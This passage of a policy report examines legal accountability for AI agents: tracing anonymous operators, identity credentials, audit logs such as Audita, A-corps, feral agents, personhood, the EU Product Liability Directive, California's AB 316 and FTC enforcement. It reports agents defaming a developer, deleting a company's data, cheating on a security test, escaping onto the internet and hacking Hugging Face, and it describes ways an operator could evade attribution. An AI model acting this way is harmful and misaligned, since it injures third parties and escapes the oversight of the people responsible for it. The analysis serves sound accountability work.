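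The operator's defence, that they neither wrote, read nor approved the post, might have helped him here. The right to speak anonymously belongs to speakers, and someone who did none of those things is not obviously the post's speaker. An operator who relied on that right would have to explain why the agent's words were their speech but not their responsibility. No court seems to have decided this yet.

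The victim also has little time. Many US states allow only a year to sue for defamation, and suing a John Doe does not always stop that period from running. Companies may delete the relevant logs long before the year is up, so a victim should immediately ask them to preserve their records. Shambaugh asked GitHub not to delete the agent's account, which helped preserve the public part of the record. If the operator is in another country, an American court can make GitHub disclose an email address but may not be able to make a foreign host or bank disclose anything.

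An operator is hardest to identify when they run both OpenClaw and an openly available model on their own computer. Investigators then have no model provider or server host to ask, and perhaps no payment to trace. Shambaugh points out that such models are already widespread on personal computers, which is one reason he wants rules that tie agents to their operators. The agent still has to connect to GitHub, so GitHub may have a home IP address on record. The operator's internet provider can match that address to a customer if it has kept its logs, though the customer may be the operator's parent or housemate.

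If the operator also hides their internet address behind a service that keeps no records, a victim could obtain every court order they seek and still find only an unused email account. GitHub could still take down the post and close the agent's account without knowing who the operator is, but the operator could open another account the same day.

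## Proposals for linking every AI agent to a person or company

To find MJ Rathbun's operator, Scott Shambaugh would have had to work backwards from a GitHub account through whatever email, server and payment records still existed. Several proposals would link an agent to a person or company before it acts. Most combine an identifier showing who is behind the agent with records of what the agent did. Some scholars want to hold the agent itself responsible when nobody is behind it.

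### Identifiers and signed permission

Most of these schemes rely on digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone with the matching public key can check. Under the scheme in *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), the owner signs a credential that names the owner and the agent and states what the agent may do and for how long. For example, Alice could let an agent buy train tickets for up to £200 until Friday, and revoke that permission sooner if the agent misbehaves.

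Agents often pass work to other agents, so a credential may be the last in a chain. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) requires every credential to be valid and the chain to lead back to a trusted party for a check to succeed. In *AI Identity*, Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung (2026) add that each step must narrow the permission. Alice's agent could ask a second agent to search for trains, but could not let it spend £300.

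A cryptographic key does not identify its owner by itself, because anyone can create one and sign a credential as Alice. Somebody has to confirm that the key is hers. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes registrars who would check the operator's government documents and biometric data, and might require a deposit that the operator loses if the agent breaks the rules.

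In *AgentDID* (2026), the issuer also checks claims about the agent, such as whether it complies with data protection rules. The paper's sample credential records a score of 0.785 out of 1 on a test of planning and tool use. That score is weak evidence of what the agent will do next because the same model can respond differently to the same input, as Otsuka and colleagues point out. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) therefore treats identity and reliability as separate things to establish.

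Whoever deals with the agent would check its credential. In Harvard Gazette's *Is that bot a Pomeranian or a wolf* (2026), Jordi Weinstock, a lecturer at Harvard Law School, suggests that a bank's website could turn away any agent without the equivalent of a dog collar identifying its owner. A shop might let agents browse but not buy. Leibo and colleagues also propose that the companies running the underlying models demand valid credentials.

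If GitHub had required a verified credential instead of just an email address, Shambaugh would probably have needed only one court order, addressed to the credential's issuer.

### Records for reconstructing an action

The PocketOS case showed that knowing who the parties are does not explain what went wrong. *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) calls for agents to produce records detailed enough to measure each party's contribution to a harm, and early enough that the agent can be interrupted before the harm becomes irreversible.

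One proposal defines a party's contribution as the probability of the harm given what happened, minus its probability without that party's decisions. If a harm was 90% likely with the tool maker's decisions and 20% likely without them, the tool maker contributed 0.7. This counts only if the tool maker could reasonably have foreseen the harm. The proposal then converts the contributions into shares of responsibility and assigns any remainder to institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or compensation schemes.

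PocketOS is a hard case for this formula. Each of the four companies could probably have foreseen and prevented the loss, so they would get roughly equal shares. The formula ignores how easily each could have acted, even though Railway had already built the missing delay for its website. It also fails if two agents independently order the same deletion. If either agent had not acted, the other would still have caused the harm, so the formula counts each agent's contribution as zero.

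Hu and colleagues illustrate their scheme with an agent that browses the web. About a quarter of the way through a task, their monitoring program flagged a badly aimed search query, with a failure risk of 0.51. It later flagged a detour to an outside search engine, with a risk of 0.43. Hu and colleagues assign responsibility for the first to the developer of an add-on tool, for not specifying where it should search, and for the second to the platform operator, for not restricting where the agent could go. But the monitor's output does not show that either omission occurred, and the user might have written a vague request. In experiments on four sets of tasks, the monitors predicted which runs would fail much better than chance. These predictions could help someone stop an agent in time, but the experiments did not test whether the scheme assigns responsibility correctly.

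Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, do test this, and their method can handle shared causes. They designed Audita for teams of AI agents and robots, and it works as follows:

1. Each agent signs every message it sends, lists the earlier messages it is acting on and states the effect it intends.
2. At regular intervals, a recorder seals the messages with a short code computed from all of them. The manufacturer, the operator, the insurer and the regulator all hold the code, so nobody can change a sealed message unnoticed.
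3. After an accident, Audita discards commands whose effects never reached the outcome. It works out which of the others would have had to change to avert the harm, then reruns the events to check.
4. For each party, it reports whether they had a duty, whether they broke it, whether they helped cause the harm and how serious the harm was.

Each party gets a score for its degree of responsibility. A party scores 1 if changing its command alone would have prevented the harm. If two parties each sent a command that was sufficient to cause the harm, preventing it would have required cancelling both, so each party scores 1/2. Failing to send a required stop command can also count as a cause. The scores need not add up to 1.

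Du and Chen tested Audita on a team of AI agents solving school maths problems, with some faults added deliberately, and on simulated accidents based on 42 public reports about robots. "Error" in the table is the total difference between the reported scores and the correct ones.

| Test | Audita | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in the maths team | Error of 0.159 | 0.589 for a language model asked to find the culprit |
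| Five types of simulated accident | Error of 0 | 0.30 to 0.34 for language models |
| 300 accidents that were nobody's fault | Blamed nobody | Language models named a culprit every time |
| Forged records | Verdict unchanged | With unsigned records, the forgeries framed an innocent party in all 450 attempts |
| 184 old logs that nobody can rerun | Found the right agent 41% of the time | 41% to 51% for language models |

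The result on blameless accidents is the most striking, because the instructions included "NONE" as a possible answer. A chatbot asked to read the logs and say who was at fault will probably name somebody, even when nobody was.

Audita's perfect score on simulated accidents shows that it applies its theory of responsibility accurately, because the correct answers follow the same theory. The score doesn't show that a court would agree with the theory. Audita's verdict also depends on a list of duties that somebody has to write beforehand. Changing only the list reversed the finding on culpability in about 70% of cases. If AI companies write the list, they will largely set their own standard of care, as OpenAI arguably did in the Walters case.

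Audita also needs conditions that few current products meet. Exact reruns require a fixed model on controlled hardware, but many companies rent models over the internet, and for those Audita can offer only statistical evidence. It also assumes that nobody steals a signing key, and it cannot trace instructions given outside the record. When Du and Chen moved 31% of the agents' coordination outside the record, Audita missed about 16% of the responsibility, though it did not assign responsibility to the wrong party as a result. MJ Rathbun's operator could have avoided detection by giving an order outside the recorded channel.

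### Which of the copies did it?

Both kinds of scheme assume it is clear what counts as one agent. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib doubt this in *How to Count AIs* (2026) and use a story set in 2030 to explain why.

In the paper's story, a man lets Claude improve his slow home internet. Claude makes seventeen copies of itself. Some of them consult a service based on an OpenAI model, while a group of small open-source models inspects nearby routers and gets advice from a mapping service called MeshBoost. The connection gets faster. Three months later, FBI agents tell him that his network has been using other people's access points, including a defence contractor's. The logs show that an agent identified as "Claude 6.1-Agent (build 3847.20b)" approved one of the routes. Nobody admits to running it, and the small models no longer exist.

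The eighteen Claudes could count as one agent, because they started out identical, or as eighteen, because each had its own task and memory. Models from different companies worked together so closely that they could also count as a single agent. Every part of a long-running agent may be replaced as its developer updates the model and its operator rewrites the instructions. Nobody can yet reliably read a model's goals from its internal numbers, so investigators have to infer them from behaviour.

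Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity. "Thin" identity ties each action to a human, such as the customer or whoever ran the unclaimed Claude. "Thick" identity sorts the AI systems themselves into lasting units, each with a coherent set of goals, so that the law can penalise the right one. They illustrate the need for thick identity with twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna is punished whenever Betty misbehaves, and Betty doesn't care about Anna, the punishment will never deter Betty.

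Proponents of thick identity want it because humans cannot watch everything their agents do. When a shop worker attacks somebody, the law can punish the worker as well as the employer, and the worker is usually better placed to prevent the attack. Proponents argue that AI agents also pursue goals and adjust to consequences, so penalties could influence these agents whether or not they are conscious.

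One proposal is the "A-corp", a company that AI systems run but identifiable humans own. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. The A-corp itself would be liable, so its owners would normally lose only what they had put into it. Courts could still hold them personally liable if, for example, they had ordered the wrongdoing, negligently created a harmful system or left the company with too little money.

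In the wifi story, the customer would own an A-corp, and Claude would hold its master key and use it to issue limited permissions, called tokens. One copy could look at the network settings but not change them, and another could spend up to $100. The small models could look at nearby routers and take notes. A national registry would list each A-corp's owners and public keys, so a bank could check any token in a fraction of a second. If a copy bought a bad service from MeshBoost, an investigator could trace the signature on the purchase to the token, then to the master key, and then to the owner.

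This works well for the purchase but poorly for the break-in. A bank refuses a payment without a valid token, but the contractor's router required only a password, which was still the factory default. The small model could have entered it without a token, leaving no signature to trace. Under the paper's rule, an action legally counts as an A-corp's only if it carries the A-corp's certificate. Investigators would need another record, such as the customer's network logs, to connect the break-in to the A-corp, and the law would need a different rule for harm to strangers.

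The argument for thick identity is also more speculative. Every agent needs money and computing power, so Arbel and colleagues expect the AI in charge of an A-corp to share control only with systems that have the same goals. They expect A-corps that choose badly to go bankrupt and the survivors to behave like single agents. Human firms work roughly like this, but nobody has tested whether groups of AI agents would. Thin identity doesn't depend on this prediction, and a registry could provide much of it without letting AI systems run companies.

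### Agents that nobody owns

Weinstock and two Harvard colleagues, Jonathan Zittrain and Josh Joseph, sort AI systems by how dangerous they are and by whether someone answers for them. Farrar (2026) explains in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* that they borrow the categories from medieval English law on dogs and wild animals.

| | Someone answers for it | Nobody answers for it |
|---|---|---|
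| **Lower risk** | Pomeranian: Air Canada's chatbot | Fox: an open-source model that thousands of people have copied and modified |
| **Higher risk** | Pit bull: a system that prioritises emergency patients | Wolf: an agent that empties a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet |

Weinstock compares AI agents that have owners to dogs, and those without owners to wild animals. The owner of a Pomeranian is liable for its mistakes, and the owner of a pit bull also faces closer regulation. Medieval communities tolerated foxes but killed wolves. Weinstock would prefer to give unowned agents, both the less and the more dangerous, reasons to follow the same rules as owned ones.

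The scheme usefully distinguishes dangerous systems that have owners from harmless ones that don't, since the two need different treatment. But people applying it can easily mistake a hidden owner for a missing one. Weinstock's example of a fox is clearly MJ Rathbun, though he does not name it. He says the agent had no owner and could no longer be controlled, but its operator was reading its messages and shut it down when Shambaugh asked.

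Farrar illustrates the wolf with an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents tried to cheat on a security test, got onto the internet and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. When Hugging Face reported the attack to law enforcement, it did not know that OpenAI was running the agents, according to SecureWorld's *AI Agent Accountability Has Gone to the Dogs* (2026). Identifiers would help in both cases because there was somebody to identify.

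An agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers could keep running after its owner dies, leaving nobody to answer for it. Weinstock also worries about agents that people start and forget, and about chains of thousands of agents in which nobody can connect an instruction with its effect. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026) calls agents without owners "feral" and borrows remedies from wildlife law. One is a ban on abandonment, which blockchain code would enforce by keeping a named human attached to each agent. Another is a bounty system in which whoever captures a feral agent becomes its owner.

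*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) considers a law modelled on Britain's Animals Act 1971, which makes the keeper of a dangerous species strictly liable for harm it causes. Someone who released an agent and lost control of it would then be liable for the harm it caused. Agents are harder to classify as dangerous than tigers, whose species has a known record, because an agent may behave well for months and then do something harmful without warning.

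### Making the agent a legal person

Leibo and colleagues would let the law treat some agents as persons for limited purposes. They regard personhood as a set of rights and duties that a society can assign separately, so an agent could face lawsuits without having the right to vote. They do not base this proposal on consciousness.

The proposals draw partly on maritime law, which lets a court arrest a ship itself and sell it to pay a claim, since the owner may be abroad or hidden behind shell companies. An agent could similarly have to register and keep money in escrow (held by a third party), which a court could use to compensate victims. The court could also cancel the registration, after which banks and model providers would refuse to deal with the agent. Requiring a human sponsor would be simpler, but a sponsor can die, disappear or argue that they neither controlled nor foresaw what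 the agent did.

Critics including Joanna Bryson, who held Microsoft responsible for Tay, object that legal personhood for AI would let people escape responsibility. A company could give its riskiest work to an agent with hardly any money, keep the profits and leave victims to sue the agent. Air Canada lost its case when the tribunal rejected what it took to be the airline's claim that its chatbot was a separate legal entity, but that claim might have succeeded under a badly drafted personhood law.

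In an abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan uses history to argue against relying on legal personhood. Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all been legal persons, but they acted through human officeholders whom the law could find, question, prosecute and replace. An AI agent may have no such officeholder. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) treats AI agents as fundamentally software and uses the law on human agents only to identify which problems to prevent.

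Leibo and colleagues can reply that they would still pursue an operator where one can be found. That removes much of the danger, but it weakens the case for personhood. A court can take money from escrow only if someone registered the agent and paid in, and the people who are hardest to find are the least likely to register or pay. Escrow would help when a registered owner dies, but so could compulsory insurance. The law would need to let claimants collect the money when there is no owner to sue, which is a much smaller change than making the agent a legal person.

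Agents are also harder to detain than ships, because an agent facing a penalty might clone itself and acquire new credentials, much as the owners of a failed company start another to escape its debts. Leibo and colleagues recognise this and want registrars to record which agent created which.

Several US states have considered bills to bar AI from legal personhood, while Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has proposed letting AI agents own and manage things and bear responsibility, according to thenote.app's *Capitalizing untethered AI agents*.

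### Anonymity, evasion and cost

People have good reasons to use an agent anonymously, such as publishing criticism of an employer or a government. Arbel and colleagues respond with a comparison to credit cards. A shop can check that a card is valid, but only the bank knows whose it is, and it discloses the name only if a court orders it to. This is a reasonable answer, but it doesn't fit well with their proposal for public records of who owns each A-corp, which would let anyone look up the owner. To preserve anonymity, the registry would have to keep owners' names confidential, and courts would need to apply something like the *Dendrite* test before ordering their release. Even then, the registry could leak, or a government could obtain it to find its critics.

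The people who most need identifying may ignore the scheme. Anyone can download an openly available model, remove its safeguards and run it without a credential. Supporters usually reply that such an agent still needs money, computing power and accounts, so sellers and platforms can refuse to serve it. Some sellers would rather not check for a credential, and Arbel and colleagues propose making businesses that fail to check jointly liable for any harm the agent causes.

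That would make fraud harder, since a thief has to move the money somewhere. It would do less to prevent harassment. MJ Rathbun needed little more than a GitHub account and a blog, and someone running a model on their own computer does not have to buy computing power. An agent could also pose as a human. Under the A-corp proposal, people acting for themselves would face no new checks, so a website's operator would first have to work out whether a visitor was an agent.

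Operators might also use somebody else's identity. Leibo and colleagues fear a market in which poor people sell their credentials to AI agents, and suggest making credentials non-transferable. But this would not stop someone from accepting £50 to register as the owner of a stranger's agent. Anyone harmed by the agent would find a person with no control over it and no money, who could easily become a moral crumple zone. Criminal penalties for false registration might deter some people, but they would fall most heavily on those desperate enough to sell their names.

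Cost matters most to small operators. Hu and colleagues concede that detailed records favour companies with more resources, but reply that lack of trust is holding agents back more than lack of speed. They cite research showing that cities that put safety and transparency first adopted self-driving cars faster. This may be true of the industry as a whole, but it doesn't help a volunteer who cannot afford the record-keeping. Arbel and colleagues offer a better answer in a lighter version of their scheme, which limits the strictest requirements to areas such as finance, healthcare and critical infrastructure. However, this version would require very little paperwork for a hobbyist's agent that posts on GitHub, as MJ Rathbun did.

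### What is in use

Companies already use some of the technology these proposals need, but the parts that would link an agent to its owner across several firms are mostly missing.

| Part | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Proving which program is running | In use, through standards such as SPIFFE |
| Permission from a person to one agent | In use, through OAuth, an older standard for giving one program limited access to another |
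| Signed permission to make a payment | Google has a protocol for this; related ones from OpenAI with Stripe and from Visa cover checkout and proving an agent's identity to shops |
| Permission passed along a chain of agents | No standard in use as of April |
| US government guidance | A concept paper from the standards agency NIST as of April, with no instructions for putting it into practice |
| Sealed records with causal analysis | Working code, tested on simulated incidents |
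| A-corps and a national registry of them | Proposal only |

The payment protocols that *Provable Authority* (2026) describes are probably the closest to what has been proposed. Google's protocol ties a customer's signed permission to the contents of a particular transaction and returns a receipt, so the customer and the shop could later check what the customer had approved.

Ordinary practice is much cruder. Otsuka and colleagues cite a survey in which only 21.9% of organisations gave agents their own identities. Another 45.6% ran them on shared keys, and the rest let them use human staff's credentials. If five agents share a key, no one can tell from the log which of them acted. An agent that borrows an employee's login has its actions recorded under the employee's name, though the employee may not have been working at the time.

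## European and American law on harm from systems that change or act on their own

An identifier or a sealed log can show who was behind an AI agent, but the victim still needs a law that makes that person or company pay. The European Union (EU) has rewritten its law on defective products to cover software that keeps changing after its sale, and the new rules apply from 9 December 2026. The United States has no federal law of this kind, though California has ruled out one defense.

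### A product that learns after its sale

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces a 1985 law. Both make manufacturers strictly liable for harm from defective products.

The new Directive covers products that companies put on the market after 8 December 2026. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed the date from 9 December. The old law covers only products marketed before 9 December, so under the original wording neither law would have covered products launched on that day.

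In Matthias's example, a robot dog learns to gallop to save battery power and knocks over a small child. The example is a good test of the new rules. Suppose the fall breaks the child's arm and the parents sue the manufacturer.

*Neue Produkthaftung* (Januschewsky, 2026) explains that a robot dog is obviously a product, but lawyers used to disagree about software. Under the Directive, software is a product whether it runs on a device or over the internet, and the provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer. "Information", such as the content of an e-book, is not a product. The Directive doesn't settle how this distinction applies to chatbots. If one recommends a dangerous dose of a medicine, a court could find a defect in the software or treat the advice as mere information.

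A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider the effect of any ability to keep learning after the sale. According to the preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product with the ability to "develop unexpected behaviour" should still have to pay for any harm that results.

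This is almost a direct reply to Matthias, who argued that it is unjust to hold manufacturers responsible for what they cannot predict. The EU treats the decision to sell an unpredictable machine as reason enough to make them pay. But the preamble only guides courts in reading the binding articles, and the parents would still have to show that the dog was defective. That should not be difficult, since people reasonably expect a toy not to run children over.

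Under EU law, warning that a product may behave unexpectedly would not protect its manufacturer from liability, because a warning cannot make an otherwise defective product safe. Warnings counted for much more in the US state of Georgia, where OpenAI's warnings helped it defeat a defamation suit by Mark Walters.

Manufacturers can normally escape liability by proving that a defect probably arose after they put the product on the market. The dog's manufacturer might therefore argue that when the dog left the factory, all it could do was walk. The Directive removes this defence if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control, including updates and machine-learning algorithms, or from a lack of updates needed for safety. A product stays within the manufacturer's control for as long as the manufacturer can send it updates. A company that supplied the dog's learning software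 and can still update it is therefore liable for what the dog learned in the family's living room.

The law can treat an AI system as a new product if learning changes it enough. Unless product safety rules set a different test, this happens when a change makes the product more dangerous and alters its performance or purpose in a way that the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee. The law then treats the product as marketed on the day it changed, and the ten-year limit on claims starts again. An AI system sold in 2025 might therefore come under the new Directive if it changed enough in 2027, though courts will have to decide how much is enough.

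The manufacturer's best remaining argument is the "development-risk defence". A company escapes liability if it proves that nobody, not just the company itself, could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available while the company controlled the product.

As with AlphaGo's moves, much depends on how the court describes what went wrong. A few weeks of testing might have revealed that the dog could learn to move fast and had nothing to stop it from doing so near children. That describes the defect better than saying the dog would gallop in this house on that afternoon, which nobody could have discovered beforehand.

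EU countries may keep existing exceptions to this defence and, under certain conditions, add new ones for particular products. Finland plans to continue without the defence. Germany and at least eight other countries are keeping it, some with exceptions for particular sectors, according to Freeman, Oberschelp de Meneses and colleagues (2025), in *EU Member States Begin Rolling Out New Product Liability Rules*.

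### Evidence and presumptions

The parents know what the dog did but nothing about its software. Once they present enough facts to make their claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence. It can also require the manufacturer to present the evidence in an understandable form, which may mean compiling new documents. The order must be necessary and proportionate. A company cannot withhold evidence merely because it contains a trade secret, but the court can restrict who sees it. These rules weaken one of the barriers to accountability that Cooper and colleagues describe.

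The parents must still prove the injury, the defect and the link between them, but the court will presume that the dog was defective in any of these situations:

- The manufacturer fails to disclose the evidence.
- The dog breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury. The preamble includes rules that require a product to keep logs.
- The injury came from an obvious malfunction in ordinary use. The Directive's example is a glass bottle that explodes.

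If the dog is defective and such a defect typically causes that kind of injury, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury.

Another presumption, probably the most important for AI, applies when a case is so technical that the parents would have excessive difficulty proving the defect or the causal link. They then need to show only that the defect or link is likely. They don't have to explain how the AI works, or even why the way it works makes the case difficult. The manufacturer can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

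These rules would have done little for Scott Shambaugh, because they oblige a defendant to hand over evidence and he had no defendant. The Directive leaves disclosure by third parties, such as GitHub, to national law.

### Whom the victim can sue

The Directive sets out who is liable, in an order designed to leave the victim with somebody inside the EU:

1. The manufacturer is liable, and so is the maker of a defective component, such as an AI model inside the dog. Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then markets it counts as its manufacturer.
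2. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the importer and the manufacturer's authorised representative are liable too.
3. If there is no importer or representative in the EU, liability extends to the "fulfilment service provider", a company that does at least two of the jobs of storing, packing, addressing and dispatching the product.
4. If the victim cannot identify any of these in the EU, the shop or other distributor may be liable. The victim asks it to name one of them or its own supplier, and it has one month to answer.

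A shop that sold the dog and cannot say where it came from therefore has to pay for the broken arm. If the shop names its supplier, it does not have to pay, and the parents can then ask the supplier where it got the dog. The same rule applies to online marketplaces that give buyers the impression that they, or a trader they control, are the seller.

If several companies are liable, the victim can claim the full amount from any of them, and the companies divide it among themselves afterwards. The victim doesn't have to settle the kind of dispute that followed the PocketOS deletion, in which each company could blame the others. A company owes the full amount even if an outsider, such as a hacker, contributed to the harm, but it may owe less if the victim was careless. Contract terms cannot limit what a company owes the victim, so a clause capping liability at a year's subscription would have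 no effect.

### Four harms outside the Directive

The European Union's Directive covers only death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological injury), damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Only individuals can claim, not companies. The Directive excludes property used exclusively for work and any data used even partly for work.

The table applies this list to four earlier cases, supposing that each had happened in the EU in 2027 with a newly marketed system.

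| Case | Harm | Does the Directive cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Tay | Offence | No. Insult and distress are not on the list, unless they cause a medically recognised injury. |
| Air Canada | Money: the extra cost of a full-price fare | No. This is "pure economic loss", meaning a loss of money without injury or damage to property or data. |
| PocketOS | Business data and a disrupted weekend | No. The claimants would be companies, and they used the data for work. |
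| MJ Rathbun | Reputation | No. Reputation is not on the list. |

The victims in all four cases would therefore have recovered nothing under the Directive. But it leaves other law unchanged, so a European in Jake Moffatt's position could still sue an airline over a misleading answer, and one in Shambaugh's position could sue for defamation.

Small changes to the facts would alter some of these results. If a coding agent deleted the only copy of someone's family photographs, its manufacturer might have to pay for recovering them. If the owner had a backup and could restore the photographs at no cost, the manufacturer would owe nothing for the lost data. A freelancer who uses one laptop for work and private life could claim for the laptop if a defective product destroyed it, but not for any files on it used for both.

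MJ Rathbun's operator would probably not be liable under the Directive even if the agent had caused a medically recognised illness, because the Directive applies to commercial activity and the operator seems to have run the agent as a hobby. The Directive also exempts free, open-source software developed or supplied outside a business. That exemption might protect the makers of OpenClaw, which would leave the companies that supplied the models as the remaining possible defendants.

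Uber's test car fits the Directive much better, because Elaine Herzberg was killed. The car was not for sale, but the Directive also treats a company that builds a product for its own use as a manufacturer, and it can apply from the first commercial use. If a court accepted that testing on public roads was commercial use, Herzberg's family could have claimed compensation from Uber without proving carelessness or arguing over how much blame Rafaela Vasquez deserved. Uber could still have asked the court to reduce the payment because Herzberg crossed in front of the car.

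The same distinction applies to Matthias's examples. The child's broken arm qualifies for compensation, but the money an executive loses by missing a meeting while stuck in a lift does not, because it is pure economic loss. The 1985 law was written with physical accidents in mind, and its successor still mostly compensates for those, though it also covers harm to data.

### Countries that have not adopted it

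EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and most seem likely to be late. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) surveyed all 27 in late summer, when only Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania had finished. Germany has since joined them with a law that its parliament passed on 8 October, Januschewsky reports. The table combines these accounts.

| Position | Countries |
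|---|---|
| Law adopted | Croatia, Germany, Hungary, Lithuania |
| Draft law by late summer | Belgium, Cyprus, Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, Italy, Netherlands, Poland, Slovakia, Slovenia, Sweden |
| First steps only by late summer | Austria, Bulgaria, Estonia, France, Ireland, Latvia, Romania |
| No known progress by late summer | Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal, Spain |

Some of the other 23 may have finished since then, as the Netherlands and Slovakia expected to do in the autumn. Austria published a draft in October, but as of 4 December its government had still not sent a bill to parliament.

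The delay matters because the Directive does not apply directly, as Freeman and colleagues point out. In a country that misses the deadline, a victim suing a private company must generally rely on the old national law, though judges must interpret it in line with the Directive as far as they can.

The new laws will also differ a little. Reed Smith notes that Finland and Sweden propose to help claimants whose difficulties are less than "excessive", although the Directive does not clearly allow this. Denmark wants to keep a separate rule that requires distributors to prove they were not at fault.

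### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of what the first leaves out. It dealt with claims that depend on fault. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the AI did. National law decides which losses count in such claims, so the proposal could have helped some people with purely financial losses. It would have covered operators as well as developers.

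The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 as part of a drive to simplify EU law. The argument returned to the European Parliament in October 2026, according to *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). Alex Agius Saliba, a Maltese Socialist, called the withdrawal "a big mistake" and urged the Commission to bring the law back. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said nobody calls an exploding phone charger innovative, and people hold its manufacturer liable. She wants a liability act that also covers the development and testing of AI.

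Arba Kokalari, a Swedish centre-right member, replied that Europe needs less regulation and that the AI Act, parts of which are not yet in force, already gives it a full rulebook. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, has taken a similar position on the risks of AI agents. The dispute does not follow party lines exactly, since Axel Voss, a German Christian Democrat, is among those who see gaps in the law.

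Van Sparrentak's comparison does not show that another law is needed, because the new product liability rules already cover a house fire started by an AI system, just as they cover one started by a charger. The case for another law depends on the harms those rules omit, such as lost money and deleted business records, and on harm that happens during testing.

Kokalari's answer has a different weakness, which is that the AI Act doesn't compensate victims. It sets rules for companies, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models for breaking them. Those fines may prevent future accidents. Kokalari could reasonably say that lawmakers should see how the new product rules work before adding to them. Even the withdrawn proposal would not have helped a victim find an anonymous operator.

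### The defence that California removed

California's Assembly Bill 316, passed in 2025, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed the person suing. Such a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (FindLaw, *California Code, Civil Code*). This rules out the kind of argument that the tribunal understood Air Canada to be making.

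Labour unions supported the bill, while the technology lobby TechNet and the state's Chamber of Commerce opposed it, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)*. The final Assembly vote was still 78 to 0 in favour, according to LegiScan's *CA AB316* (2025).

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted", and it is certainly narrow. It does not make anyone strictly liable. Someone suing for negligence in California must still prove a lack of ordinary care. Defendants also keep all their other defences:

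- Causation: the defendant's conduct did not lead to the harm.
- Foreseeability: the defendant could not reasonably have expected the harm.
- Comparative fault: other people or companies were also to blame, so the defendant should pay only part of the damages, or none.

MJ Rathbun's operator could not argue in a Californian court that the agent had acted on its own. But the operator could argue that the attack was unforeseeable, using evidence that nobody had ordered it and that the agent's settings were mild. Both arguments would rest on mostly the same facts. The companies involved in the PocketOS deletion could likewise keep blaming one another.

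The change still matters because a defendant can no longer use the machine's independence as a complete defence and has to address what a person in its position should have expected. The law therefore applies the instrumental view of technology in lawsuits, without requiring a judge to decide whether that view is true. Matthias's argument survives as a defence that the harm was unforeseeable, which is weakest where similar incidents are already public. Judges will probably have to decide some awkward cases, because "the AI did it autonomously" and "I did not cause it" can be very similar claims.

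### The FTC and the idea of a tool

Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, made a similar point about AI agents on 25 September 2026, saying that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan reports in *A view from DC* that Ferguson also criticised language that treats agents like people, calling it an attempt to shield companies from liability for what they had caused. Calling an agent "rogue", as Railway's chief executive did after the PocketOS deletion, is presumably an example of such language.

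Ferguson thinks it is too early for new laws and that the FTC should first use its existing powers. Within days, news organisations reported that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, partly over agents that had operated outside their test environments.

This was a change of emphasis for Ferguson. Two years earlier, he had objected to an FTC order penalising Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews, and warned that such penalties could discourage innovation. The FTC cancelled the order under his chairmanship. The two positions are compatible because Rytr's customers would have deceived people using its tool, whereas agents that leave a test environment belong to the company running the test.

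His comparison to tools fits someone who gives an instruction and gets what they asked for. It is less useful in difficult cases like PocketOS, where the agent did something nobody had asked for. The FTC doesn't need the comparison, because the law it enforces bans unfair practices that cause substantial injury consumers cannot reasonably avoid, and a company can break that law without intending harm.

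Ferguson also said "audit trails tell the real story". Zweifel-Keegan takes this to mean that companies will need detailed logs of who authorised a task, what the agent could do and what limits applied. If so, the FTC may get companies to keep the kind of records researchers have proposed, even without a new law.

### Why hacking laws may not reach an agent's developer

*They can book trips and manage work projects* (Chesterman, 2026) describes how OpenAI's systems broke into the systems of Hugging Face and others in July 2026, during security evaluations rather than after a release. A person who did this deliberately would probably have committed a crime, but it is much less clear that anyone at a company running such a test has committed one.

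The main US law on hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, applies to people who "intentionally access" a computer without permission. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that this intent requirement makes the Act hard to apply to agents. Ohm agrees with Ferguson that an agent's actions are not independent of its creators. But suppose a company tells an agent to look for weaknesses in the company's own server, and the agent uses a password it finds there to break into someone else's. The company did not intend the break-in, and the law does not recognise software as having intentions. Victims who sue under the Act face the same problem, although they may be able to sue for negligence instead.

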